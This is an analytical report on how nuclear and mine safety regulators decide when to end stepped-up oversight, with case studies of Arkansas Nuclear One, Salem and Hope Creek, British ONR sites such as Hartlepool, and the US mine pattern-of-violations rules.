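Entergy operates Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant near Russellville. On 31 March 2013, workers were moving a 525-ton generator part out of the turbine building when a temporary lifting rig collapsed and damaged plant equipment, according to Talk Business & Politics' *Feds say Entergy’s Arkansas nuclear reactors need more oversight*. The NRC issued Yellow findings in June 2014, and both reactors went from Column 1 to Column 3. The plant also had defective flood barriers, and some barriers shown in the design had never been installed. The barrier problems led to another Yellow finding, and the NRC moved both reactors to Column 4 on 4 March 2015.

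Entergy's *ANO Comprehensive Recovery Plan* set out the company's repairs, and the NRC drew on it for a confirmatory action letter dated 17 June 2016. By then the plant had spent 15 months in Column 4 without the letter, which defined what it had to do to leave. The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, also run by Entergy, waited more than a year and a half for its letter. The NRC waits because it wants to learn from the broad inspection what is wrong before it decides what the firm must fix. Still, the NRC's regional office could write provisional criteria for the known problems on a plant's first day in Column 4 and add to them later.

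The NRC (2016) expected the actions in the Arkansas letter to be adequate if Entergy carried them out effectively and inspectors validated them. The actions dealt with the causes of the Yellow findings, the plant's methods for finding and correcting faults, human performance, equipment and engineering, and safety culture. The first two areas alone included more than 50 actions, from labelling flood barriers to retraining the people who investigate faults.

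NRC teams visited six times between August 2016 and December 2017 to check the work. They left about a dozen actions under those two headings open at the first review, usually because Entergy still had something to do. NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2018) records that at the sixth visit they examined 35 actions that the plant's managers had judged complete and effective, and closed 34.

The exception concerned gaps in the barriers against internal flooding. Entergy had tested a hatch by releasing smoke on one side. If the seal leaked, lower air pressure on the other side would draw the smoke through. The inspectors asked how the firm knew the pressure was lower. Staff measured it while the team was on site and found it slightly higher, so the smoke test would not have shown a leak. This cast doubt on every seal in that building that the firm had tested with smoke. The firm had completed the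 action and had test results to support it, and the flaw in the test came out only because an inspector asked about the method.

Another action, on the oversight of contractors, had failed its first review in 2016. Entergy had judged it effective using information only up to mid-2015, before a refuelling shutdown that autumn and before the 95003 inspection. When the inspectors came back, they checked five projects that Entergy had evaluated and a sixth that Entergy had left out because it had stopped the work early. A firm that chooses which projects to evaluate can easily leave out the ones that went badly, even without meaning to mislead.

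Some of the other evidence was weaker. For its training on recognising risk, the firm showed that 98 percent of site staff had attended. For a new approach to decision-making, it defined success as more than 90 percent attendance at group discussions. Attendance shows that an action is complete, but it shows very little about whether people decide differently. The inspectors therefore interviewed operators, maintenance staff and engineers, some of whom gave examples of work they had questioned because of its risk. These examples are better evidence, although people who know why inspectors are there may pick their best ones.

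The NRC had closed the letter and returned the plant to Column 1 by 19 June 2018, according to the slides in its *Briefing on Results of the Agency Action Review Meeting* (2018). *Entergy Making Ops Fixes at Pilgrim Plant Even as Shutdown Looms* (2018), from the trade newsletter ExchangeMonitor, still listed the plant in Column 4 a day later, so the change was probably very recent. The plant had spent about three years and three months in Column 4. NRC staff told the commissioners that performance had improved and "appears sustainable". Entergy was still upgrading procedures and equipment, including the service water system, which supplies cooling water and was one of the six areas inspectors had focused on.

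The plant's later record is mixed. In early 2020 the NRC recorded a Green finding after a worker entered a high-radiation area improperly. In 2022 it issued another because Entergy had failed to identify and correct a late notification during an emergency exercise. That November it cited the plant because Entergy had not measured the thickness of ageing buried service water pipes, and Entergy was still reporting on its return to compliance in June 2023. All three findings were Green, so they don't suggest that the NRC released the plant too soon. But two concerned weaknesses that the recovery was supposed to fix, in how the plant corrected known faults and maintained its service water system.

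### How long to watch

Before relying on a clean record, a regulator should work out how often an unimproved plant would produce one by luck. Suppose a type of failure used to occur four times a year, at random and at a constant rate. If nothing has changed, the probability of no failures in *t* years is

P(0) = e⁻⁴ᵗ

The probability that a plant that has not improved at all will still have a clean record is e⁻², or 0.135, over six months and e⁻³, or 0.05, over nine months. A regulator that waits for six clean months will therefore release about one in seven of these plants. Waiting nine months reduces this to one in 20.

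To keep the risk that an unfixed fault stays away by chance at 5 percent, the clean period in years has to be about three divided by the fault's previous yearly rate. A fault that used to occur monthly needs three clean months, and one that occurred yearly needs three years. A serious accident expected once in 20 years would need 60, so for rare accidents the regulator has to count more frequent events that precede them, such as failed tests and near misses. Inspectors at Arkansas Nuclear One could not wait to see whether another lifting rig would collapse, so they looked at how the firm wrote contracts and reviewed the risk of projects.

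The regulator also has to consider how often its rule would keep an improved plant under closer oversight. The table compares a plant that still has four failures a year with one that has cut them from four to one.

| Rule for release | Chance that an unchanged plant passes | Chance that the improved plant passes |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 6 months | 13.5% | 61% |
| No failures in 9 months | 5% | 47% |
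| At most 1 failure in 15 months | 4% | 64% |
| At most 3 failures in 24 months | 4% | 86% |

Nine clean months protects the public fairly well but holds back more than half of the plants that have reduced their failures by three quarters. A longer period with a few permitted failures is just as strict with unchanged plants and much fairer to improved ones. Many officials would find it hard to defend a rule that allows three failures, but it separates the two plants better than a demand for perfection does. (If one failure could kill people, the regulator should of course not permit three, and should count something less serious.)

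The period also needs a fixed start. If the firm can leave after any nine clean months in a row, an unchanged plant with four failures a year has about a 44 percent chance of qualifying at some point in three years. The regulator can avoid most of this risk by setting the dates in advance and using a longer period for a second attempt.

These figures assume that the regulator knows the old failure rate. Four failures in one year could easily come from a plant that averages two a year, and such a plant would have a 22 percent chance of going nine months without a failure. The figures also assume that staff report every failure and use the equipment as much as before. During this period the plant is under unusual pressure, with inspectors visiting every quarter and senior managers paying close attention. Good results may not last once that pressure eases, which is the best argument for a taper.

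### Turning a vague criterion into a testable one

When the NRC stepped up its oversight of the San Onofre plant in 2010, it planned to stop once inspectors had verified four things. One was that the plant was "addressing corrective action backlogs and correcting emergent technical issues", in the NRC's summary. A firm that closes one old item a week is addressing its backlog, and so is a firm that closes a hundred. For the backlog, a testable version could look like this, with numbers that are only illustrative:

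| Element | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Measure | Safety-related corrective actions that are past their original due date, and the quality of those the firm has closed |
| Threshold | None is more than six months late, except for work that needs a reactor shutdown, which the firm finishes at the next one. In a random sample of 50 closed actions, at most one is inadequate |
| Period | The firm meets the deadline test at the end of four quarters in a row. The sample comes from actions it closed at least six months earlier |
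| Verifier | NRC inspectors choose the sample and check the work at the plant |
| Relapse | One missed quarter restarts the count. Two missed quarters in the two years after release bring back the extra inspections |

Using the original due date prevents a firm from clearing its overdue list by moving the dates. The sample guards against hasty closures. A sample of 50 would pass only about 3 percent of the time if one in ten closed actions were inadequate, but about 74 percent of the time if one in 50 were. The six-month wait allows time for poor repairs to fail.

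A firm could still get around this version by classifying awkward repairs as unrelated to safety, so inspectors would also have to check some of the classifications. The firm could also put its best people on the backlog and neglect everything else. No single measure prevents that, so inspectors still need to walk around the plant and check for problems that aren't being counted.

Regulators leave out the relapse rule more often than any other part. Without one, a region that sees the backlog growing again has to make the whole case for extra oversight a second time, and may put it off. The rule also lets the firm know in advance what will happen, and lets officials act without first admitting that they released the firm too early.

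### Leaving too early and never leaving

The early deviations for Indian Point 2, Cooper and Davis-Besse suggest that the NRC's first exit rules released plants too early.

Pilgrim is harder to judge because it was due to close permanently by June 2019, the same year it returned to normal oversight. That left almost no time to find out whether its improvement would continue under normal oversight. The plant had entered Column 4 in 2015, after it failed a supplemental inspection and left a set of problems open for more than five quarters, a time limit the NRC has since dropped. In June 2018 the NRC saw improvement but had yet to assess whether it would last. In 2019 the plant moved straight from Column 4 to Column 1. Entergy's *Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station Returned to Normal Regulatory Oversight* quotes the site vice president on the "thousands of hours" of extra reviews and inspections that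 came first.

In October 2005, the NRC approved a deviation allowing extra oversight of Indian Point, in New York, because radioactive water was leaking from a spent fuel pool and the sirens for warning local residents were unreliable. It renewed the deviation in December 2006, 2007 and 2008, the last two times because the plant had not met the exit criteria. The final renewal ran through 2009, and the agency's public list shows no later one, so the extra oversight lasted a little over four years. Indian Point 2 had also been under an earlier deviation that began in 2003.

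A long stay under extra oversight can be justified. The five plants that reached Column 4 between 2001 and 2005 generally spent a long time there, which the GAO attributed to the more intensive inspections and to the breadth of the plants' problems and the repairs they needed. But a criterion that depends on the state of the ground can keep a competent firm under extra oversight for years, because contaminated groundwater is slow to deal with however well the firm behaves. For a similar leak at Vermont Yankee, the NRC planned to end the extra oversight once Entergy had answered its demand for information and had procedures that would reliably monitor the contamination, detect changes in time and track the clean-up. Entergy could meet those conditions long before the water was clean, and the NRC never renewed that deviation.

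Some criteria also depend on how fast the regulator works. Another San Onofre condition was that allegations had been resolved, which depends partly on how quickly the NRC investigates them. A firm shouldn't have to stay under increased oversight because an investigator is busy. The regulator can count only the allegations that need action from the firm, or set a date after which open cases no longer delay the exit.

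The annual renewals at Indian Point did have the advantage that someone had to make the decision again each year. According to the list, the 2007 renewal covered the groundwater and the sirens, and the 2008 renewal covered only the groundwater. Releasing a firm from each part as it finishes is a good way to keep one slow repair from holding up the rest. A renewal memo should also state which criterion the firm has missed, by how much, and who has to act next. If these details are the same two years in a row, the criterion itself may be the problem.

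A firm that sees no way out of stepped-up oversight has less reason to keep trying, much as Ayres and Braithwaite argued, and the inspectors assigned to it can't visit other plants. Releasing a firm too early usually does more harm than releasing it too late, since the public bears the risk, but a regulator that can restore oversight quickly can release firms a little sooner.

### Changing the criteria midway

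A recovery can take years, and some actions that seemed right at the start turn out to be wrong. At Arkansas Nuclear One, Entergy had promised a tool to help staff choose the least risky option. It found that its first version, a written aid, did not work well, so it put guidance on risk into its staff handbooks instead. It had also promised a new guide for people who manage contracts, but improved existing instructions instead. The inspectors accepted both changes because they judged that the new actions met the original purpose. If they had insisted on the exact wording, Entergy would have had to keep a tool it knew was ineffective.

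So the firm should be free to propose a different action as long as the required result stays the same, but it should have to tell the regulator beforehand. Pilgrim's letter of August 2017 required Entergy to notify the NRC in writing when it had completed the measures and if it intended to change them, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2017). If a firm reports a change only when it asks for release, inspectors will be judging finished work and will find it awkward to refuse.

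Changing the required result is more serious. If the regulator tightens it because officials have become more cautious, it breaks its agreement with the firm, and other firms will notice. But if inspectors find a serious fault that nobody knew about when the regulator wrote the criteria, the regulator should act on it. The NRC allowed for this at Arkansas Nuclear One by stating that the letter did not prevent further steps over violations found in later inspections. It is usually simpler to treat the new fault as a separate matter with its own criteria, so that the firm still gets credit for the work it has finished.

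Loosening the result that a criterion requires needs even more care, because by then the firm and the inspectors will both be tired of the process, and perhaps nobody involved will object. The firm has also already influenced the terms, since the commitments come largely from its own recovery plan. A regulator can protect itself by publishing the old wording, the new wording and the reason for changing it, and by having someone outside the inspection team approve the change. It should not loosen a criterion only because the firm has failed to meet it.

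## A complete case: Salem and Hope Creek, 2003 to 2006

The Salem and Hope Creek nuclear plants share a site on the Delaware River in New Jersey. Salem has two reactors and Hope Creek has one. By 2003, equipment there kept failing after the owner, PSEG Nuclear, had supposedly fixed it, and some staff doubted that managers wanted to hear about problems. From August 2004 to August 2006, the NRC gave the site more oversight than the Action Matrix called for. The agency has released many of the letters, memos and assessments, so an outsider can follow the case from the first complaints to the return to routine inspections.

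### The first complaints

In December 2002 a complainant wrote to the NRC that PSEG had created a hostile work environment in which staff could not properly resolve nuclear safety issues. The letter became an exhibit in an NRC investigation of whether the firm had retaliated against a senior engineer. In March 2003 the NRC opened a cross-cutting issue at all three reactors because of repeated Green findings about poor diagnosis, late repairs and recurring equipment failures. That September it recorded an allegation of significant problems with the site's safety-conscious work environment.

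Nancy Kymn Harvin, a former manager, also took her concerns to the NRC. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, PSEG had fired her, allegedly for speaking up about safety. The NRC (2005) told a critic that information from Harvin and others, together with its own inspections, had led it to start a special review of the site in late 2003.

The number of allegations had little to do with the NRC's decision to step up oversight. The agency received only seven about the site in 2003, according to *Request for Renewal of Deviation to the Action Matrix* (2005), a memo by Collins, then head of the regional office. That is half the NRC's 2024 threshold for a closer look at a three-reactor site. The count rose to 25 in 2004, after the agency had made its concerns public.

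For the special review, NRC staff interviewed more than 60 current and former employees and reviewed several years of inspections and allegations. An inspector read the interview transcripts, or colleagues' summaries of them, and sorted the main points under five headings to find patterns (Wingfield, *Review of Information Contained in Transcripts*, 2004).

On 28 January 2004, the NRC sent PSEG's chairman its interim results in a letter, *Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2004). The NRC had found no serious safety violations. But operators and senior managers had disagreed about how to run the plants when equipment failed, particularly if a repair might mean a shutdown or a longer outage. The agency doubted that managers had dealt with the effect of these disputes on staff. It asked PSEG to do its own in-depth assessment and send a plan within 30 days.

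In notes prepared for press questions, the NRC said that the letter did not affect the Action Matrix. The matrix required very little of these plants. According to the GAO, Salem 1 had a White finding for a failed part on an emergency diesel generator, and Hope Creek received one in May 2004 for a broken rotating screen in its service water system. Each finding only placed the plant in Column 2 and led to one supplemental inspection.

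In the first of these inspections, in October 2003, the inspectors touched on the wider problem. PSEG had repaired the generator, but they were not confident that the company reliably tracked and carried out the other changes recommended in its analysis. The NRC was not satisfied until it returned in September 2004.

### What the owner's assessments found

By May 2004 PSEG had sent the NRC three outside assessments, including a staff survey that the consultancy Synergy carried out in December 2003.

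The second came from a Utilities Service Alliance team, drawn mostly from other nuclear plants, that spent five days at the site in March. The team listed nine weaknesses and no strengths. It scored the site in 12 areas, and equipment reliability (2.33) and the corrective action programme (2.40) had the second and third lowest scores. According to PSEG Nuclear (2004), the highest score, 2.96, was for learning from experience elsewhere, which the team also listed as a weakness.

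The team gave many examples. In November 2003 the lower part of a circulating water pump at Salem broke off and fell into the water intake. PSEG repaired the pump, but the same parts fell off again a month later. Hope Creek's emergency diesel generators had more than 160 outstanding maintenance reports. Quality assurance staff felt they had lost some of their "teeth" because earlier senior managers had encouraged them to write in more neutral language.

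The third assessment was PSEG's direct response to the January letter. James O'Hanlon, a former president of the power company Dominion Energy, led the team. In *PSEG Plan for Assessing and Improving the Work Environment* (2004), Ferland planned to start with about 60 interviews and decide later whether to hold more. The team held 190. PSEG Nuclear's *Assessment Results and Plans for Improving the Work Environment at Salem/Hope Creek* (2004) reports that staff would raise nuclear safety concerns, but some hesitated because old problems remained unresolved or because they feared retaliation. A significant fraction did not see the employee concerns programme as a real option. The team found no systematic retaliation, but it judged managers ineffective at recognising and dealing with a possible chilling effect. It also judged PSEG's quarterly self-evaluations of the work environment ineffective.

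The NRC finished its review in July 2004 and largely agreed. In an internal email, *Issuance of the Salem and Hope Creek Work Environment Letter*, staff noted that the firm's assessments "had very similar findings". The NRC and the firm's assessors had both heard from people who thought the company put production first. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because O'Hanlon's team had used NRC inspection reports as one of its sources.

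The team was also not fully independent. PSEG's quality assurance manager was a member and led the team's review of programmes such as the one for employee concerns, so the assessment would not count as third-party under the NRC's current definition. This probably did little harm in 2004, since the results were so critical.

### The deviation of August 2004

In June PSEG sent the NRC an action plan that included training, a better employee concerns programme and an Executive Review Board to check proposed personnel decisions for signs of retaliation. PSEG would also report 17 metrics every quarter. Five, such as trust between managers and employees, came from staff surveys. Ten covered equipment and repairs, including maintenance backlogs, repeat faults and evaluations whose due dates the firm had extended. The other two tracked the review board's decisions and how many people asked the concerns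 programme for confidentiality or anonymity.

On 23 August the NRC's executive director approved a deviation from the Action Matrix. The regional office argued that the actions in Columns 1 and 2 were too limited to check whether PSEG was improving its work environment. The commissioners had also chosen in the 1990s to handle such concerns case by case. The same month, the NRC opened a second cross-cutting issue, this one on the work environment.

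The deviation allowed additional inspections and brought senior NRC managers to the site more often. A coordination team of regional and headquarters staff, including specialists in work environments, met monthly and reviewed the metrics each quarter.

The exit test required PSEG's self-assessment to conclude that the firm had made "substantial, sustainable progress" and an NRC review to confirm that conclusion. It set no target for any of the 17 metrics.

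### Setbacks and critics

On 10 October 2004 a steam pipe failed at Hope Creek. Within days Harvin was in touch with the NRC again, and the NRC (2004) recorded her view that PSEG had not improved its work environment. The agency later issued a White finding for an October 2004 drain-line failure at the plant, which resulted from a degraded valve that PSEG had not properly evaluated or corrected.

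On 29 November 2004, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained to the NRC that its investigations were too slow. A letter of that date, *Safety Culture Problems at the Salem and Hope Creek Generating Stations*, described a coming public meeting on the subject as an implicit admission by the NRC and PSEG that there had been "dark ages" of neglect and oppression. The NRC replied that it took the concerns of Harvin and others seriously and pointed to its special review. ISHN's *More safety culture problems in nuke industry* reports that PSEG's head of nuclear operations claimed only "fragile progress" at the meeting.

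Some critics compared the site to Davis-Besse and asked whether it should shut down. The NRC answered that the plants had operated with acceptable safety margins and that it had found no serious violations and no breakdown in the work environment. This was a reasonable case against a shutdown order, but it was less reassuring about the work environment, because Davis-Besse's ratings had also been good.

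In January 2005 Exelon, a power company that planned to merge with PSEG, took over management of the site. Lochbaum objected in *UCS letter about SCWE at Salem / Hope Creek* (2005) that Exelon's record on work environments was worse than PSEG's.

The change of management led to the most awkward episode of the case. On 7 January PSEG announced that it was replacing three officers and various managers, and it had not put the decisions to the Executive Review Board, which was seven months old. PSEG hired a consultant and a lawyer to find out why. Thompson and Thebaud, in *Report of the Independent Review Team*, gave four reasons:

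- The board could object to a decision but had no power to approve one.
- Exelon's contract entitled it to install its own managers.
- The changes affected key members of the board itself.
- The executives did not think PSEG had promised to use the board in such unusual circumstances.

The third reason is the best, but PSEG could have asked outsiders to stand in for those members, as it did when it had the decisions reviewed afterwards. All the managers who lost their positions had at some time done something the law protects, such as raising a safety concern. Thompson and Thebaud concluded that this played no part in the decisions. They may well be right, but the board existed so that staff would not have to accept such decisions on trust.

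The two reviewers also concluded that the changes had not significantly harmed the work environment. This part of their report is weak evidence, because PSEG had not asked them for a site-wide assessment and their 31 interviews were with the affected managers, the decision-makers and others with relevant information. NRC inspectors recorded the lapses as a Green finding but not a violation. In his memo that July, Collins listed the inconsistent use of the board as one reason some workers doubted it was wise to raise issues.

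### The renewal of July 2005

The deviation had been in force for nearly a year when Collins asked to extend it to the middle of 2006. PSEG had new managers and new programmes, but the NRC had yet to see substantial progress on the underlying problems. Equipment failures had continued to force unplanned shutdowns and power changes. An enlarged inspection team had recorded six Green findings that spring and seen weaknesses in how PSEG identified, evaluated and corrected faults, according to the NRC (2005).

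Allegations were coming in even faster, with 22 in the first half of 2005. About half of those received under the deviation concerned the work environment. Some of the increase may have come from workers who had learned that the NRC was listening. Handling the extra allegations took about one full-time member of the NRC's regional staff.

The plan for the next year was to add two inspectors to a team examining problem-solving, check about eight extra samples of PSEG's corrective actions at each station, and send a separate team to inspect the work environment. The extra oversight would take the equivalent of 2.29 full-time staff, or about 28 percent of the region's budget for inspections aimed at particular plants. A region could not staff many deviations on this scale at once.

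In the renewal, the NRC kept the two-part exit test but listed three things it would consider in applying it: whether the cross-cutting issue on the work environment had been resolved, how serious the inspection findings were, and whether the number and nature of allegations still pointed to significant problems. The first added little because the NRC planned to close that issue once the same two conditions were met.

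### How the site returned to routine oversight

The work environment team visited in September 2005 and found that staff had become more willing to raise concerns, though some work groups still viewed their work environment negatively. In March 2006 the NRC closed the issue on problem-solving, which had been open for three years. That month PSEG concluded that its work environment improvements were substantial and sustainable, and it commissioned eight people, mostly from the nuclear industry, to check that conclusion.

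In May, PSEG's chief nuclear officer, Levis, sent the NRC the results in the *Safety Conscious Work Environment Peer Assessment Report* (2006). The peer team had spent two weeks at the site and interviewed more than 170 people. Its conclusions can be compared with those of O'Hanlon's team two years earlier.

| Question | May 2004 | May 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Will staff raise nuclear safety concerns? | Yes, but some hesitate | Yes, according to everyone interviewed |
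| Do they trust the employee concerns programme? | A significant fraction do not see it as a real option | They are generally willing to use it |
| Do managers deal with retaliation and chilling effects? | No systematic retaliation, but managers handle chilling effects poorly | Yes |
| Does the corrective action programme work? | The process is sound, but staff do not carry it out well | Better, and equipment is more reliable |

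The first row shows the least change, since most people had also told the 2004 team that they would speak up. About half of the people interviewed in 2006 also gave their answers in groups, where it is harder to admit to being afraid. The change in attitudes to the concerns programme is more convincing, because in June 2005 NRC inspectors still found many people who would not use it because they doubted it would protect their confidentiality.

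According to Levis, the number of open corrective actions fell by 59 percent during 2005, and the backlog of corrective maintenance that staff could do with the reactors running fell by 90 percent. Important safety equipment was also available more of the time that year, so at least some of the repairs seem to have worked, although closing items too hastily could explain part of the declines.

The peer team also had ties to earlier work for PSEG. Four of its eight members had taken part in assessments of the site in 2004 or 2005, including a lawyer from the firm that had helped PSEG review the personnel changes of January 2005. The peer team's leader had been on call to advise O'Hanlon's team. Some of this continuity was useful, because two members had helped with the harsh assessments of 2004 and could judge how much had changed. But a regulator should also want some assessors who have never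 worked for the firm.

The peer team still wanted PSEG to follow up more vigorously on its plans for the departments with weaker work environments. It also warned against unnecessary management changes, because it had found that staff valued the consistency of the current leaders. Whether the improvements were "sustainable" therefore depended partly on managers whom Exelon had brought in under a contract.

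According to the NRC's web page *Hope Creek and Salem*, an NRC team did its own inspection in June 2006 and agreed with PSEG. Staff also reviewed the metrics, findings and allegations, though the page doesn't give the number of allegations in 2006. On 31 August the NRC closed the work environment issue and returned the site to routine inspections, some of which would still cover the work environment. After making this decision, the NRC announced in *Closure of Safety Conscious Work Environment Issue at Salem and Hope Creek* (2006) that it would hold an open house for local residents.

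### Would the scale have caught it?

Without the deviation, the NRC would have inspected a diesel generator, a rotating screen and a valve, and accepted each repair separately. It could have kept the problem-solving issue open, but it concluded at the time that the standard process lacked adequate tools to monitor the work environment or PSEG's corrective actions. The key evidence came from interviews, and the matrix did not provide for interviews about the work environment at plants in Columns 1 and 2.

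An NRC official told the GAO that the safety culture rules of July 2006 would have made the deviation unnecessary. Those rules let the agency ask a firm for a culture assessment once the same cross-cutting issue had appeared in three assessments in a row. Under them, the NRC could have asked for one at Salem and Hope Creek around March 2004, two months after it actually did. But the NRC also had to check for two years whether PSEG did what it had promised, which was harder, and it deviated again at San Onofre and Palisades after the new rules took effect. Under the May 2026 rules, the White findings would still put the reactors in Column 2.

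### Was the exit test too dependent on the firm?

It seems odd that the NRC made PSEG's self-assessment the first condition for release just after O'Hanlon's team had judged the firm's self-evaluations ineffective. The arrangement let PSEG choose when to claim success. It also gave NRC inspectors a conclusion to confirm, and people who set out to confirm something are less likely to notice evidence against it.

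On the other hand, PSEG's opinion could not end the oversight without the NRC's agreement. The agency had its own interviews from 2003, its own team inspections nine months apart and a steady supply of allegations, so it did not have to rely on what PSEG reported. Making the firm commit itself first also helps, because managers who have told the regulator that a problem is solved will be embarrassed if inspectors disagree. But the NRC never had to overrule PSEG, so the case doesn't show how firmly it would have held to its own assessment.

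The more serious weakness was that the exit test had no measurable standard, so neither Harvin nor Lochbaum could have used it to work out whether the site had passed. PSEG already reported 17 metrics. The NRC could have picked a few, such as repeat faults in safety equipment and survey answers about trust in managers, and set a level for each that the site had to hold for a year.

### The plants in 2007

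An inspection team returned in March 2007 to examine how Salem dealt with its problems. The NRC (2007) judged the corrective action programme effective. Staff were logging about 17,000 notifications a year, and the workers inspectors interviewed felt free to report safety concerns. The team recorded four findings, all Green.

One problem resembled earlier ones. A strainer on a Salem service water pump had tripped five times since March 2006, the month PSEG declared its improvements sustainable, and the firm had not found or corrected the cause. The last trip put the pump out of service for 44 hours, and PSEG then replaced the strainer assembly. The inspectors also learned that a job draining radioactive resin, which should have taken less than an hour, had taken more than 36 because of a blockage. Operations and radiation protection staff knew about the blockage, but nobody entered it in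 the corrective action programme until the inspectors asked.

These failures are small compared with those of 2003, and the NRC's public list shows no later deviation for either plant. But the 2007 inspection provides little evidence about Hope Creek, where the steam pipe had failed. The team covered that plant only for two findings about a drug and alcohol testing programme it shared with Salem.

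## Entry and exit rules in other industries

NRC officials decided when to start extra oversight of Salem and Hope Creek and, two years later, when to end it. Other regulators have combined fixed rules and judgement in different ways. Britain's nuclear regulator relies on judgement for both decisions, while the US rules for mines and nursing homes rely heavily on numerical criteria. US bank and aircraft regulators have limited a firm's growth or production until it has fixed its problems.

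### British nuclear sites

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives each licensed nuclear site in Britain one of three attention levels: routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. Under ONR's *Framework for the assignment of regulatory attention levels*, reissued in August 2026, inspectors rate a site against a list of indicators and then choose an overall level. No particular number of findings puts a site in any level. The indicators for nuclear safety include the site's incidents, its leadership and whether it has made the safety improvements it agreed to. If inspectors have no evidence on an indicator, they may rate it routine, which favours sites they have examined less.

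A site can move up a level of regulatory attention twice for not finishing fixes. Repeatedly failing to deliver an agreed improvement programme is one ground for enhanced attention to workplace health and safety, and a "sustained failure to respond to enhanced regulatory attention status" is then a ground for the highest level. The NRC dropped its nearest equivalent, the five-quarter rule, in 2026.

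ONR sets the levels once a year and can also review them during the year. Inspectors start drafting them in October, directors and then ONR's leadership team compare them across sites, and firms hear the result by the end of March. For a site above the routine level, the director has to confirm that ONR's approach will bring it back to routine "over an acceptable timeframe". If the level is the same as last year's, the director also has to ask whether the site is making progress.

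A site can have different attention levels for different subjects. In November 2024 ONR returned Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear site, to routine attention for physical security after two years of inspections, but kept it at the highest level for cyber security.

EDF's Hartlepool, a two-reactor power station in north-east England, has now moved up to a higher level of regulatory attention twice. *Nuclear site moved into enhanced regulatory attention*, published by the regulator ONR in April 2025, lists concerns about conventional health and safety, the number of incidents and the production of nuclear safety cases (the documents that justify running the plant). EDF had already submitted an improvement plan, and ONR was confident that it would address these concerns.

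That confidence proved misplaced in November 2025, when two technicians came into contact with pressurised hydraulic oil while disconnecting a joint during maintenance. EDF had not given them the information they needed to work safely, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and ONR issued an improvement notice in January. EDF later complied with the notice, according to ONR's home page.

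In December, after unplanned outages at both reactors, inspectors examined how the station was run. They rated its management systems red, the worst rating, and found that turnover among staff and senior managers had reduced the site's knowledge and experience. ONR's *Hartlepool* (2026), the lead inspector's summary, advises EDF to cut its extensive improvement plans down to a credible one that it has the time and resources to deliver. ONR had approved of the original plan eight months earlier.

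ONR moved Hartlepool to the highest level in March 2026. *Nuclear site moved into significantly-enhanced regulatory attention* (ONR, 2026) gives three reasons. Two were the same as the year before, but the third was now the delivery of agreed improvements. ONR sent the site a letter, held a "holding to account" meeting with senior managers and assigned a second site inspector, according to its quarterly site report (ONR, 2026). It also suspended the formal safety inspections it had planned up to July so the station could concentrate on its improvement plan and on returning to service.

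ONR's framework allows for fewer formal inspections when performance worsens, and there was a reasonable case for this at Hartlepool. The site had more plans than it could carry out, and formal inspections take up the time of the managers who have to do the repairs. The two site inspectors could still attend meetings and watch work in the field.

The disadvantage is that the public record becomes less informative just when people have most reason to read it. On an unannounced visit in May, inspectors found that staff were not checking their belongings for contamination rigorously enough as they left the radiation area. ONR's *Hartlepool* (2026) records that the inspector chose not to rate the visit, on the grounds that a rating would only distract the station. The inspector also saw senior leaders holding people to account more, and attributed this mainly to two new managers. Without a rating,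 outsiders will find it harder to compare that visit with a later one and judge whether the site has earned its release from closer oversight.

Hartlepool was still at the highest level in October 2026. According to the chief nuclear inspector's annual report, quoted in nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026), the number of events rose consistently while EDF was carrying out its first improvement plan. Most of the events concerned workplace safety, and some workers were hurt. EDF reported 36 incidents between January 2025 and May 2026. ONR still considers the station safe to operate, and EDF intends to generate electricity there until March 2028, so there may be little time left to find out whether any recovery lasts.

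Aldermaston, where AWE makes and maintains nuclear warheads, entered enhanced attention in 2013 because of ageing facilities and delays to new buildings, and left in March 2025. ONR's *Nuclear site returns to routine regulatory attention after safety improvements* credits AWE with better leadership, organisational capability, decision-making and internal challenge, and with improving the condition and maintenance of the ageing facilities, but gives no figures for any of these improvements.

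In the year before ONR released Aldermaston from closer oversight, five incidents across Britain met its criteria for a formal investigation, and two of them happened at Aldermaston, according to ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector’s annual report on Great Britain’s nuclear industry* (2025). One was a workplace safety incident and the other involved radiation. A large site can have two bad incidents in a good year, so the decision may still have been right. But ONR did not explain in its announcement how it had weighed the incidents, and there was no published standard that others could use to weigh them.

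The Devonport dockyard, which maintains the navy's submarines, stayed in enhanced attention nearly as long as Aldermaston, from 2014 until 2026. ONR's announcement, *Nuclear site returns to routine regulatory attention after safety improvements*, has the same title as Aldermaston's and gives almost the same reasons. A site that has been in enhanced attention for ten years may well need it, but by then the public learns very little from the label. The yearly check on progress should help, provided that directors are willing to say how many years is "acceptable".

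### US mines

The strictest automatic penalty in the five regimes applies to American mines. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) can notify an operator that its mine has a pattern of "significant and substantial" violations, meaning ones reasonably likely to cause a reasonably serious injury or illness. If an inspector finds another such violation within 90 days, the operator must withdraw miners from the affected area until it fixes the violation. Each later significant and substantial violation brings another withdrawal order.

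Congress added this power after two explosions at the Scotia coal mine in Kentucky killed 26 people in March 1976. The mine had a long record of violations. Its operator tended to fix each problem when an inspector cited it and then let it return, so ordinary citations had not changed how the mine was run.

MSHA publishes the figures it uses to screen mines. A mine qualifies for review under either of two tests, both covering the most recent 12 months:

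- It has at least 50 significant and substantial violations. It also has either eight or more of them per 100 inspection hours or a high degree of negligence in at least a quarter of them. In addition, it has at least 0.5 of the more serious citations and orders per 100 inspection hours, and worse injuries than the average for its type of mine.
- It has at least 100 significant and substantial violations and at least 40 of the more serious citations and orders.

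When a mine meets a test, MSHA still considers mitigating circumstances before it decides. These can include a corrective action programme that the operator has agreed with the agency and is carrying out.

A mine leaves the programme if an inspection of the whole site finds no significant and substantial violations, or if MSHA issues no withdrawal order in the first 90 days of the notice. The operator knows exactly what it has to do, and officials can't keep the mine in the programme just because they feel uneasy. But the inspection test is much harder for a large mine to pass than for a small one.

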